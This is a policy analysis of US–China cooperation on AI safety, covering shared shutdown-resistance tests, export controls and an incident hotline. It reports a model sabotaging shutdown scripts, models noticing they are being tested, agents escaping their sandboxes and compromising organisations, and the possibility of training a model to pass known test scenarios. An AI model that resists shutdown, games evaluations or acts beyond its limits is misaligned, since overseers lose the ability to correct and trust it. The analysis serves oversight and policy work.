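A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone without authority from setting off a nuclear weapon. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without permission would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both governments could see the benefit, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets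 about the weapons.

RAND uses the story to argue that the United States may again want to make a rival safer out of self-interest. It also notes that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made the sharing easier. When the United States considered sharing the locks with China and Pakistan, a lack of such contact got in the way, even though other circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND therefore suggests starting conversations with Chinese AI experts before a safety technique is ready to share.

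American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan's army to keep its weapons closer to readiness, increasing the overall danger. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American-made locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A Chinese laboratory might have similar suspicions about American safety software, which is a good reason to share designs that it can inspect and build for itself.

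The comparison holds best for accidents and people acting without authority. Neither the United States nor China gains if a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent, or if a criminal steals a model. The leading country can also share a safety technique without asking for anything in return, because it benefits whenever its rival uses the technique.

The comparison with nuclear locks fails in other ways. RLHF made language models far more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The American engineers also had a device that worked, while AI developers still have no reliable way to make a model do only what they intend. Governments keep their locked weapons in their own hands, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards. And the two governments owned all the weapons, whereas most AI models belong to private companies, which may have commercial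 reasons to refuse to share.

The fear about Pakistan applies even more strongly to AI. RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. If a technique halves the chance that an AI system fails on a military task, but the army then uses such systems for three times as many tasks, the expected number of failures rises by half. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also used the image of brakes, but to argue for cooperation, saying before the May 2026 summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", as AI Safety in China reported. Both points are fair, and which matters more depends on whether the army would have used the systems without the technique.

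RAND concludes that it would be safer for the United States to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss topics such as risk management, red lines and incident reporting. It adds that Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations as of January 2025 required in some form. Bucknall and colleagues agree that protocols are suitable for cooperation but think that some technical work, especially on verification, is too. Their position is stronger than RAND's on tools that only check a claim, because measuring how much computing a company used does not make its models more capable.

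Civilian nuclear power offers a less dramatic precedent. *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how American and Soviet experts exchanged information on reactor safety for years during the Cold War. The exchanges stopped after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and resumed only after the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. The two countries' experts then held productive meetings soon after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. If the summit had come a year later, they might have been meeting for the first time in years while the crisis was still under way.

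### An example: does the model resist being shut down?

A test of whether a model lets people switch it off would suit both countries. China's third AI Safety Governance Framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script, and Bessent wants the two governments to share methods for keeping humans in command. The Singapore Consensus lists "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing AI agents.

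Palisade Research, an American non-profit, ran a well-known version of this test in 2025. It gave OpenAI's o3 model mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before o3 had finished them. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Without that instruction, it did so in 79 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the model may simply have treated finishing the task as the priority, and in their tests the resistance disappeared once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority.

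If American and Chinese laboratories developed such a test together, it would do little to advance AI capabilities overall, since knowing that a model resists being stopped does not make it more capable. But a model that stops reliably might be easier to sell, so companies might use it more widely. The rival could also gain a little from seeing how experienced testers build realistic tasks for agents, because developers train models on similar tasks.

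The test requires no knowledge of weapons or power grids, so it would expose few national secrets. It could still reveal how a company monitors its models and where that monitoring fails. A hostile partner might hide harmful code in the testing software, or train its model to pass the known scenarios while leaving it free to resist in others, then present the score as proof of safety.

How serious these risks are depends on how much the two sides share:

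| What they share | What it allows | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **A definition** | Both sides count the same behaviour as resistance | One side chooses wording that flatters its own models |
| **A method** | Each side can run a similar test on its own models | The rival learns techniques for building capable agents |
| **A test set** | Both sides can run exactly the same scenarios | Developers train on the scenarios and spoil the test |
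| **Results** | Each side learns how the other's models behave | They may reveal weaknesses, and the recipient cannot easily check them |

A definition might say that a model resists if an authorised person clearly tells it to stop and it then does anything to prevent or delay stopping. The dispute over Palisade's test shows that the two sides would need to agree on what "clearly" means. They would also have to decide whether a model that finishes saving a file before it stops has resisted. They could settle such questions without revealing anything about their models, so a definition is the easiest thing to share, though it doesn't by itself show whether a model is safe.

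Sharing the method would also reveal how to set up the computer, how to word the instructions and how many times to run the test. Without these details, the results would mean little. In Palisade's test, the same model resisted 7 or 79 times in 100, depending on the instructions. The number of runs matters too. A model that resists 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of never resisting in 100 runs, so a laboratory that reports no resistance in 100 runs has shown only that the true rate is probably below 3%. If it reports none in 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

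The exact test scenarios are harder to share, because once they circulate they may end up in training data, and models may learn to recognise them. The Singapore Consensus describes a case in which Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an Anthropic model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how the model would otherwise behave. A sensible compromise would be for the two countries to exchange a few sample scenarios and each write new ones in secret.

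Results would be the most informative thing to share, but the hardest to trust. The laboratories could first compare their methods on an open-weight model that both can download. Suppose an American laboratory runs the test 200 times on Kimi K3.1 Pro and counts 12 cases of resistance, while a Chinese laboratory counts 40 in 200. The model is the same and the gap is too big to be chance, so the laboratories must be testing or counting differently. They could find the difference before either reported on a secret model. No company would have to give a foreign laboratory special access, and each laboratory could run the test on its own computers with software it had inspected.

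### What experts on both sides propose

Chinese experts have asked for more exchange on evaluations than RAND would recommend. Xiao Qian suggested exchanges on testing methods and talks on terminology and risk frameworks, according to AI Safety in China. Cai Cuihong's list of proposed exchanges also includes methods for red-teaming models, detecting deepfakes and tracing where content came from.

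These proposals fit the four-risk analysis fairly well. Terminology and risk frameworks are protocols, and tracing content is a form of verification. Sharing methods for evaluating models is more sensitive, because the side with the better methods gives away more in an equal exchange. If RAND is right that Americans lead in technical safety, Washington has reason to be more selective than Beijing about which methods to discuss. In 2024, Singer similarly advised the British government to examine each technical exchange with China to make sure it did not improve Chinese capabilities.

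*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, July 2026) is the most detailed recent American proposal. The paper proposes that government experts meet regularly to explain how they test models before release, reduce the risks they find, and keep models inside safe environments. Neither side would make its precautions conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. It is what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination.

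This approach avoids much bargaining, and it makes sense for any test worth running regardless of what the rival does. A company that learns a better way to find faults in its own model benefits even if no Chinese company uses the method. The approach helps less with precautions that a company avoids because it would lose its lead by taking them. MacCarthy and Schonander's initial list of subjects also includes AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, although tests for these are the hardest to share. Their third subject, failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure, would be an easier place to start.

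They want to keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda because it is politically impossible in Washington. They would discuss the safety of open models, but would not press China to stop releasing them. The Singapore Consensus also treats research on making open models safer as a shared interest, and recommends work on removing dangerous knowledge from them so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in. American and Chinese companies could both use such a method without opening their closed models to each other.

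At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested two more specific subjects, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026): tests for loss of control and tests of models that behave differently once they notice they are being tested. He also asked how to build sandboxes (closed environments for testing models) that models cannot escape. Agents from both countries had escaped their test environments that summer, so each side had a practical reason to want the answer. Better sandboxes do little to make a model more capable, although a detailed account of one laboratory's defences would also help someone trying to break into it.

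### What the two countries have tested together

There appears to be no public record of the American and Chinese governments testing an AI model together. The Straits Times reported that Bessent expects them to exchange testing practices, which would be a much smaller step than a joint test.

Other governments have gone further. The American and British safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. A month earlier, an international network of such institutes had tried out a joint testing exercise using British and Singaporean software. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that China does not belong to that network. Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious schemes fail, and that bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums would be an important first step.

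The two countries test models in parallel, and their methods have grown more alike. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for severe risks were converging with American and British ones. But according to the paper, Chinese developers know about Western companies' tests for dangerous capabilities and have not yet adopted them systematically. Similar methods at one leading laboratory are therefore weak evidence of what most Chinese companies do before a release.

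The nearest example of a joint test between competitors is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. They nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models again in 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #82*. The 2025 tests showed that competitors can examine each other's models without handing over the weights. But both companies are in San Francisco and under the same laws, and even they did not complete the later agreement, so a similar exchange between an American and a Chinese company would probably need both governments to approve it first.

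## Do export controls help or hinder safety talks?

Any exchange of safety tests between the two countries would happen while the United States restricts China's supply of advanced chips. Since October 2022, it has barred most exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. Some American experts think these controls will eventually make China bargain seriously about AI safety. Others think the controls convince Chinese officials that "safety" means containing China.

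### The case for maximum pressure

McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, and earlier worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department. In May 2026, just before Trump went to Beijing, he made the fullest case for pressure. The Chinese government had long sought an AI dialogue, mainly, he thinks, as a way to get technology. Chinese leaders and companies call the chip controls the biggest constraint on their AI, and Chinese diplomats complained about the controls in Geneva in 2024.

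China also distrusts arms control. McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to Soviet decline. Chinese leaders have also had no scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American and Soviet leaders learned to fear a catastrophe. McGuire expects them to treat any limit on Chinese AI as arms control, and to refuse or break it as long as they think they can catch up and don't fear punishment.

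McGuire sees three ways to change this. The United States could loosen its controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves well. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing. Or it could tighten the controls and widen its lead, which he recommends. He argues that if China were far behind and afraid of American AI, it would want limits on that AI and might accept limits on its own in return. It would also be more likely to keep its word, because better American models would help Washington catch cheating and retaliate.

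McGuire wants the talks confined to safety, with export controls off the agenda, so China's gain from a deal would be limits on American AI rather than chips. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a country two years ahead has little reason to limit itself, and McGuire says China would have little leverage to make it do so. Chinese strategists who think great powers use arms control to protect a lead would also see a proposal from a United States two years ahead as proof of that view.

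Cold War history only partly supports his view. The first American–Soviet nuclear agreements, in 1963, came when the United States was far ahead, but also nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. The two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

### Do his figures hold up?

McGuire writes that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025, explains his method for similar estimates, which multiplies the number of chips that Huawei and Nvidia are likely to make by the performance of each chip. If Huawei made a million AI chips in 2026, it would produce less than 3% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it made two million, a deliberately generous assumption, the figure would be 4% or 5%.

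Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar estimate of less than 4% in 2026, and projects that the figure will fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output would be roughly 99 times Huawei's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

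Chinese developers have more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates what Chinese companies own, and Epoch AI's customs data show where chips have ended up.

| Source | What it measures | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, May 2026 | Chinese output in 2026, compared with all US firms | About 2% |
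| McGuire, December 2025 | Huawei's output in 2026, compared with Nvidia | Under 3%, or 4–5% on generous assumptions |
| Epoch AI | Huawei's output in 2026, compared with Nvidia | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI | Chinese ownership of the world's leading AI chips, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI | AI computing power located in China, out of all added since 2022 | About 10% |

McGuire's 2% is a good estimate of what Chinese factories make, but it is much too low for what Chinese laboratories can use, because they also have access to smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from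 the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, some 9 million were available for anyone to rent.

McGuire's other figure, that tighter controls could lengthen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, is harder to check because he does not show how he reached it. He reports that the computing power used to train a frontier model has grown about 4.2-fold a year. The United States has received 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022, about seven times China's share. If computing power were all that mattered, a country with a seventh as much would match a given training run roughly 16 or 17 months later.

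A lead of 18 to 24 months would fit Chinese developers having about 9 to 18 times less computing power. The measured lead is only three to eight months, so they must be making up the difference in other ways, such as more efficient methods, rented chips or copying. McGuire's forecast of an 18-to-24-month lead is possible if the United States cuts off most of those other ways, but it is optimistic. CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants to keep the export controls, concludes in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that the controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

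### The case against

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the same think tank as McGuire, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, according to the news site Domino Theory. He argues that the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI, so the United States would give up little by bargaining them away.

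Paul Triolo of DGA Group, an advisory firm, objects more to how Americans justify the controls. In May, Anthropic published a memo calling for tighter controls, arguing that if Chinese AI models catch up, companies in both countries will rush their releases and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls, but the race models give some support to its fear of a close contest. Triolo replied that if Americans publicly attribute Chinese progress to theft and loopholes, technical safety talks will become "harder, not easier".

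Xiao is the most persuasive Chinese advocate of this view, partly because she also faults Beijing. She lists the chip controls with other measures, including American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, and Chinese action against Anthropic's Claude. She fears "a cycle of escalation" that could undermine the dialogue both governments have agreed to. The more often American officials cite security to restrict ordinary products, the less Chinese officials will believe them when they raise biological weapons.

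The controls may also push China to do without American chips. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* argues that the controls led China to invest far more in its own semiconductors. It sees China's order to its big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips as a sign of confidence in domestic ones. McGuire thinks China was more likely holding out for better chips when it refused Nvidia's weaker H20. If so, the tactic worked. Washington then approved the much stronger H200, partly because officials feared that Huawei was becoming a real competitor.

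Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency and Epoch AI's forecast can both be right, because they measure different things. Forkast cites a Bernstein Research projection that Chinese chips will meet 55% of domestic demand in 2027, up from 17% in 2023, and that supply will exceed demand by 2028. Suppose Chinese customers want 100 units of computing power and Chinese factories make 55, while Nvidia makes 3,000. China then supplies 55% of its own market but makes less than 2% as much as Nvidia. A country can become self-sufficient in this sense and still have too little computing power to train the largest models.

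China's growing self-sufficiency in chips reduces what Washington can offer or threaten to withhold in safety talks. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei. A Chinese company that has rebuilt its software around Huawei chips has less reason to ask its government for a deal with the United States. But China's leading developers still depend on Nvidia chips in other countries, so Washington has some leverage left.

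### Chips for safety

Mallaby's bargain has a practical problem even for people who dislike the controls. Chips keep working for years after delivery, and the United States could not take them back if China broke its promises on safety. China could do so the next day, possibly without anyone noticing. McGuire calculated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more new computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Rented access to chips would suit such a bargain better, because the owner can cut off a customer who breaks the terms.

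Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any "chips for safety" deal but favours talks. He thinks talks have a better chance than in 2024 because Chinese institutions now take extreme risks more seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for such risks gave results similar to Anthropic's. Singer proposes that the two sides discuss how to organise red-teaming and other tests, but keep secret any specialised biological data and the prompts that draw sensitive information out of a model.

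MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls off the agenda, and they rule out trading better chips for Chinese limits on open-source models. But they add that Washington should not use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, a condition Chinese officials would welcome. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. As they see it, the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce what each already thought.

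McGuire, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander therefore mostly agree on how the talks should be conducted. They all want narrow talks about safety, with no bargaining over chips. McGuire differs in thinking that such talks will achieve little unless Washington also tightens its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks can go ahead whether it does or not.

China would still have to agree to an agenda that excludes chips. If it will accept a burdensome limit only in return for something, keeping chips out of the talks prevents the United States from offering what China most wants.

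### What the pressure has done to Chinese developers

The best recent evidence of the controls' effect is a Reuters report of 26 November, based on anonymous sources. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not finished it, and new American limits on rented computing power could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computers overseas.

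If Chinese developers as a whole slowed to half the American pace, they would fall six months further behind each year. An eight-month lead would then take 20 months to grow to 18 months. That is roughly the result McGuire wants, but it would require a complete and lasting cut-off. Z.ai has already partly worked around the problem with GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs like models with two or three trillion.

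Part of Z.ai's delay came from American companies' defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one, rather than from export controls. In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's countermeasures. One stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning, and the other isolates newer models from older ones.

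American officials call distillation theft. China's Commerce Ministry says that Chinese AI companies have grown through basic research and long-term investment. The Reuters report is some evidence against the ministry's claim, because better defences would have delayed Z.ai only if it had been relying on American models' answers. But the report does not show how much of Z.ai's progress came from those answers, and a laboratory that distils can also do good research of its own.

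In safety talks, diplomats could leave distillation to the companies, because Anthropic can protect its models without any action by the American government. But sanctions would make distillation a dispute between governments. By mid-October, despite months of speculation, the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation.

### What Washington did while it talked

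American pressure on China was uneven in the months before the two presidents agreed to a dialogue in May 2026. The Trump administration loosened the rules on chip sales in one important respect. In December 2025 it announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200s to China, and in January it approved limited exports. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip China could buy before. But the administration kept its ban on the B30A, a Chinese version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design.

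In June, the US government extended export controls to AI models themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander report that it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public altogether. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable but still confined the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. Such an order can serve both safety and American advantage, which makes it hard for a Chinese official to tell which was the motive.

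More restrictions followed the September summit. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms* (2026) reports that on 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. Washington also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's Commerce Ministry condemned both moves the next day. But according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), it also hoped the United States would "make good use of" the AI dialogue.

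On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a new rule on chips. Under the rule, reported by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences to import the most advanced chips, because Washington fears that buyers there will pass them on to China. Data centres anywhere in the world also need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). This blocks much of the computing rental that Moonshot relied on.

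The timing looks like an attempt to gain leverage before the summit, and Reuters noted that Trump often threatens Beijing over technology ahead of such meetings. But the department also had a domestic reason to act. News reports had accused it of ignoring Nvidia chip smuggling, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, was under pressure to enforce the controls. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) adds that the administration was divided over chip sales and that Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the Situation Room earlier that month. The rule is therefore poor evidence that Washington had adopted McGuire's strategy.

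China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion," said it went against the two countries' common understandings, and threatened countermeasures, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

### China's own export controls

By then China had proposed controls of its own. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explains. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final.

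Some measures in China's draft export rules resemble what an American safety official might propose. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one of the Commerce Ministry's aims was to prevent misuse that could threaten critical infrastructure.

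Other parts are about keeping valuable technology in China. Rong Zhihui 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article on how the "AI ban" shook the world, connects the draft to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April. Under the draft, the core technology of a large model needs a licence if the model meets any of these conditions:

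- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so Rong expects it to affect ERNIE 5.0, which is closed, but not the published versions of the other two. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and websites. The draft makes commercial sense for China, but it does not address the main danger of open-weight models.

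China's Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. That may be true, but the draft weakens the Chinese argument that technology controls show bad faith about safety, because Beijing now also restricts AI exports in the name of national security while asking for cooperation. Officials from the two countries might find it useful to compare how each defines AI tools for hacking.

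### Whose predictions came true?

McGuire expected China to refuse any real limit on its AI. China has accepted none, but Washington has not offered to limit its own AI either, so this is weak evidence about Chinese intentions in particular. There is less support for his claim that Beijing uses talks to win technology. Chinese officials kept demanding an end to American restrictions, yet they agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel without any published concession on chips. His central prediction, that China will bargain seriously once it is far behind, has not been tested because China has never been 18 months behind while the two countries were talking.

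The dialogue survived the October sanctions, and the presidents discussed AI three days after the November rule, so opponents of controls were wrong if they meant that new restrictions would end the talks. They may still be right that restrictions hinder the talks. There is no public record of a separate round of AI talks in November, and Chinese experts may say less in a meeting than they would have without the new rules, though nobody outside the talks can measure this.

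No one has tried Mallaby's bargain either. The United States loosened its export rules on H200 chips a few months before the dialogue began, but there is no sign that it asked for a safety commitment in return.

The agreements of 2026 are weak evidence that American pressure works, even though China accepted them while most of the controls remained. McGuire himself writes that China had long wanted an AI dialogue, so agreeing to one was hardly a concession. The bigger change was in Washington, where Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials who had earlier played down the dangers. In May, Bessent instead credited the American lead.

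Trade could also explain the agreement. Both governments wanted to preserve their truce, and according to BigGo Finance they were negotiating tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods. An AI dialogue was an easy way to keep relations friendly. Pressure, alarm and trade were all present in the same few months, and any one of them could have led to a modest agreement like this.

These explanations may be easier to tell apart over the next few months, because the trade truce expires in January 2027 and the November rule will have had time to affect Chinese developers. If the truce collapses and the dialogue stops with it, trade was probably sustaining the dialogue. If the dialogue outlasts the truce and concentrates on cyberattacks, alarm over the new models is the better explanation. McGuire's theory would gain the most support if trade stayed calm, Moonshot and Z.ai fell well behind, and Beijing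 then offered a limit on its own AI that it had refused before.

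## What would a working incident channel and a checkable agreement need?

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents but have published almost nothing about how it would work. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after a warning.

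In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) counts the incident channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other without limiting what either can build. Such a measure needs no inspectors, but an agreement that restricts AI development needs some way to catch a country that breaks it.

### What counts as an incident?

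In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, propose defining an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not count.

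Most of the known cases would probably not count either. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several from summer 2026. Besides the escapes of OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations, and Google's Gemini acted outside the limits of its tests. These cases were alarming, but none seems to have required a large emergency response.

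A high threshold stops officials from contacting each other about minor problems, but it could also leave the line unused for so many years that officials forget how to operate it. A second, routine level of contact would help. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes formal incident reports from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge. Officials could discuss near misses in the routine exchange and reserve the emergency line for serious incidents.

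Elmgren and Koh also want regular non-emergency contact to keep the channel working. Kelly and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology after the September summit, advised Washington and Beijing to start talking regularly before the first AI crisis.

Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state from the channel, and would not use it to argue about blame. Those limits make sense once people know what happened, but in the first hours they usually don't. The rules should therefore let officials send a message before they know whether an incident was an accident.

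### Who would answer?

The United States and China have two publicly known crisis lines, a general one from 1998 and a military one from 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the general line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the military line unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon dispute in 2023. Even when the military line works, officials need 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

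The military line has had at least one apparent success. According to Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, American officials learned in 2020 that the Chinese army feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reportedly used the line to reassure his counterpart. Most crisis calls are secret, so the public record may make these lines look worse than they are.

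In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), the China scholar Carla Freeman attributes the silences to a hierarchy in which nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A faster connection would not shorten that delay, but the leaders could approve a few replies in advance, so that a duty officer could at least confirm that a message had arrived and that engineers were looking into it.

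Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel, with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The State Department already hosts the American end of a similar centre for nuclear risks, and CAISI has contacts at the developers. For the Chinese end, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which has both technical knowledge and access to the leadership. Both pairings are sensible, but the Treasury has led the talks so far, and CAISI is short of staff. Asia Society found that no American institution is clearly responsible for working with China to reduce AI risks.

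Specialists disagree about whether the military should take part. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline for AI, because automated cyber defences could strike back at each other before anyone understands what happened. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies, which they think are less likely to cut contact during a quarrel. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would include both, in separate subgroups, and also bring in companies. They model this on an agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. It has lasted since 1998, but its meetings were among those China cancelled over Pelosi's visit.

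### What should a message contain?

The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 was a teletype, which sent and printed text, rather than the red telephone shown in films. The Cuban missile crisis had shown both governments how slow their ordinary channels were. Ruhl writes that the Soviet embassy in Washington had been giving its telegrams to a Western Union messenger and hoping he went straight to the office. Text gave translators time to work and left a record. Operators tested the line every hour, and both sides encoded their messages with keys exchanged beforehand.

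American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet officers watching the aircraft on radar might otherwise have suspected a hostile purpose. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents and missile launches, which gave the line a defined use.

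A first message about an AI incident could be just as short. It might contain:

- when the incident began, and which systems it may have reached
- whether anyone authorised it, if the sender knows
- technical details that would help the other side find and stop the AI system
- how sure the sender is, and when the next message will come.

A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, would show that the message came from the right office, though the message could still be false. Proof of the sender matters more than it did in 1963, because AI can imitate an official's voice. The line should also avoid the public internet, which the incident itself might disrupt.

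### One accident, with and without a channel

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company on a Friday night. It breaks into a Chinese electricity distributor while looking for more computing power and crashes the control computers, cutting off power to a city.

| Hour | Washington, without a channel | Beijing, without a channel | Both, with a channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | Knows nothing | Knows that a city has lost power | No difference yet |
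| **2** | Knows nothing; the company has noticed odd traffic | Knows that an intruder came through American servers | Beijing asks about it; Washington starts calling developers |
| **4** | Knows nothing; the company has stopped one copy of the agent | Suspects an American attack | The company admits the agent is its own; Washington sends Beijing the details |
| **8** | Hears from the company and tries to reach the Foreign Ministry | Has heard no explanation and prepares to retaliate | Chinese engineers find a second copy in a hospital network and remove it |
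| **24** | Finds Chinese hackers in an American power network and cannot tell why they are there | Has a diplomatic note that reads like an excuse | Both have the company's records; Beijing is angry and wants compensation |

Most of the difference comes from Beijing's question at hour two. The American government did not know about the accident, so it could not have warned anyone. A channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings.

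The scenario assumes that the company answers its phone and tells the truth. American law may not require it to do so in time, since even New York's 72-hour deadline would be far too late here. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, identify a gap in the proposed system: it has no role for private companies. Each government needs a list of night-time contacts at its own developers, and the developers need a duty to answer.

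### False and late warnings

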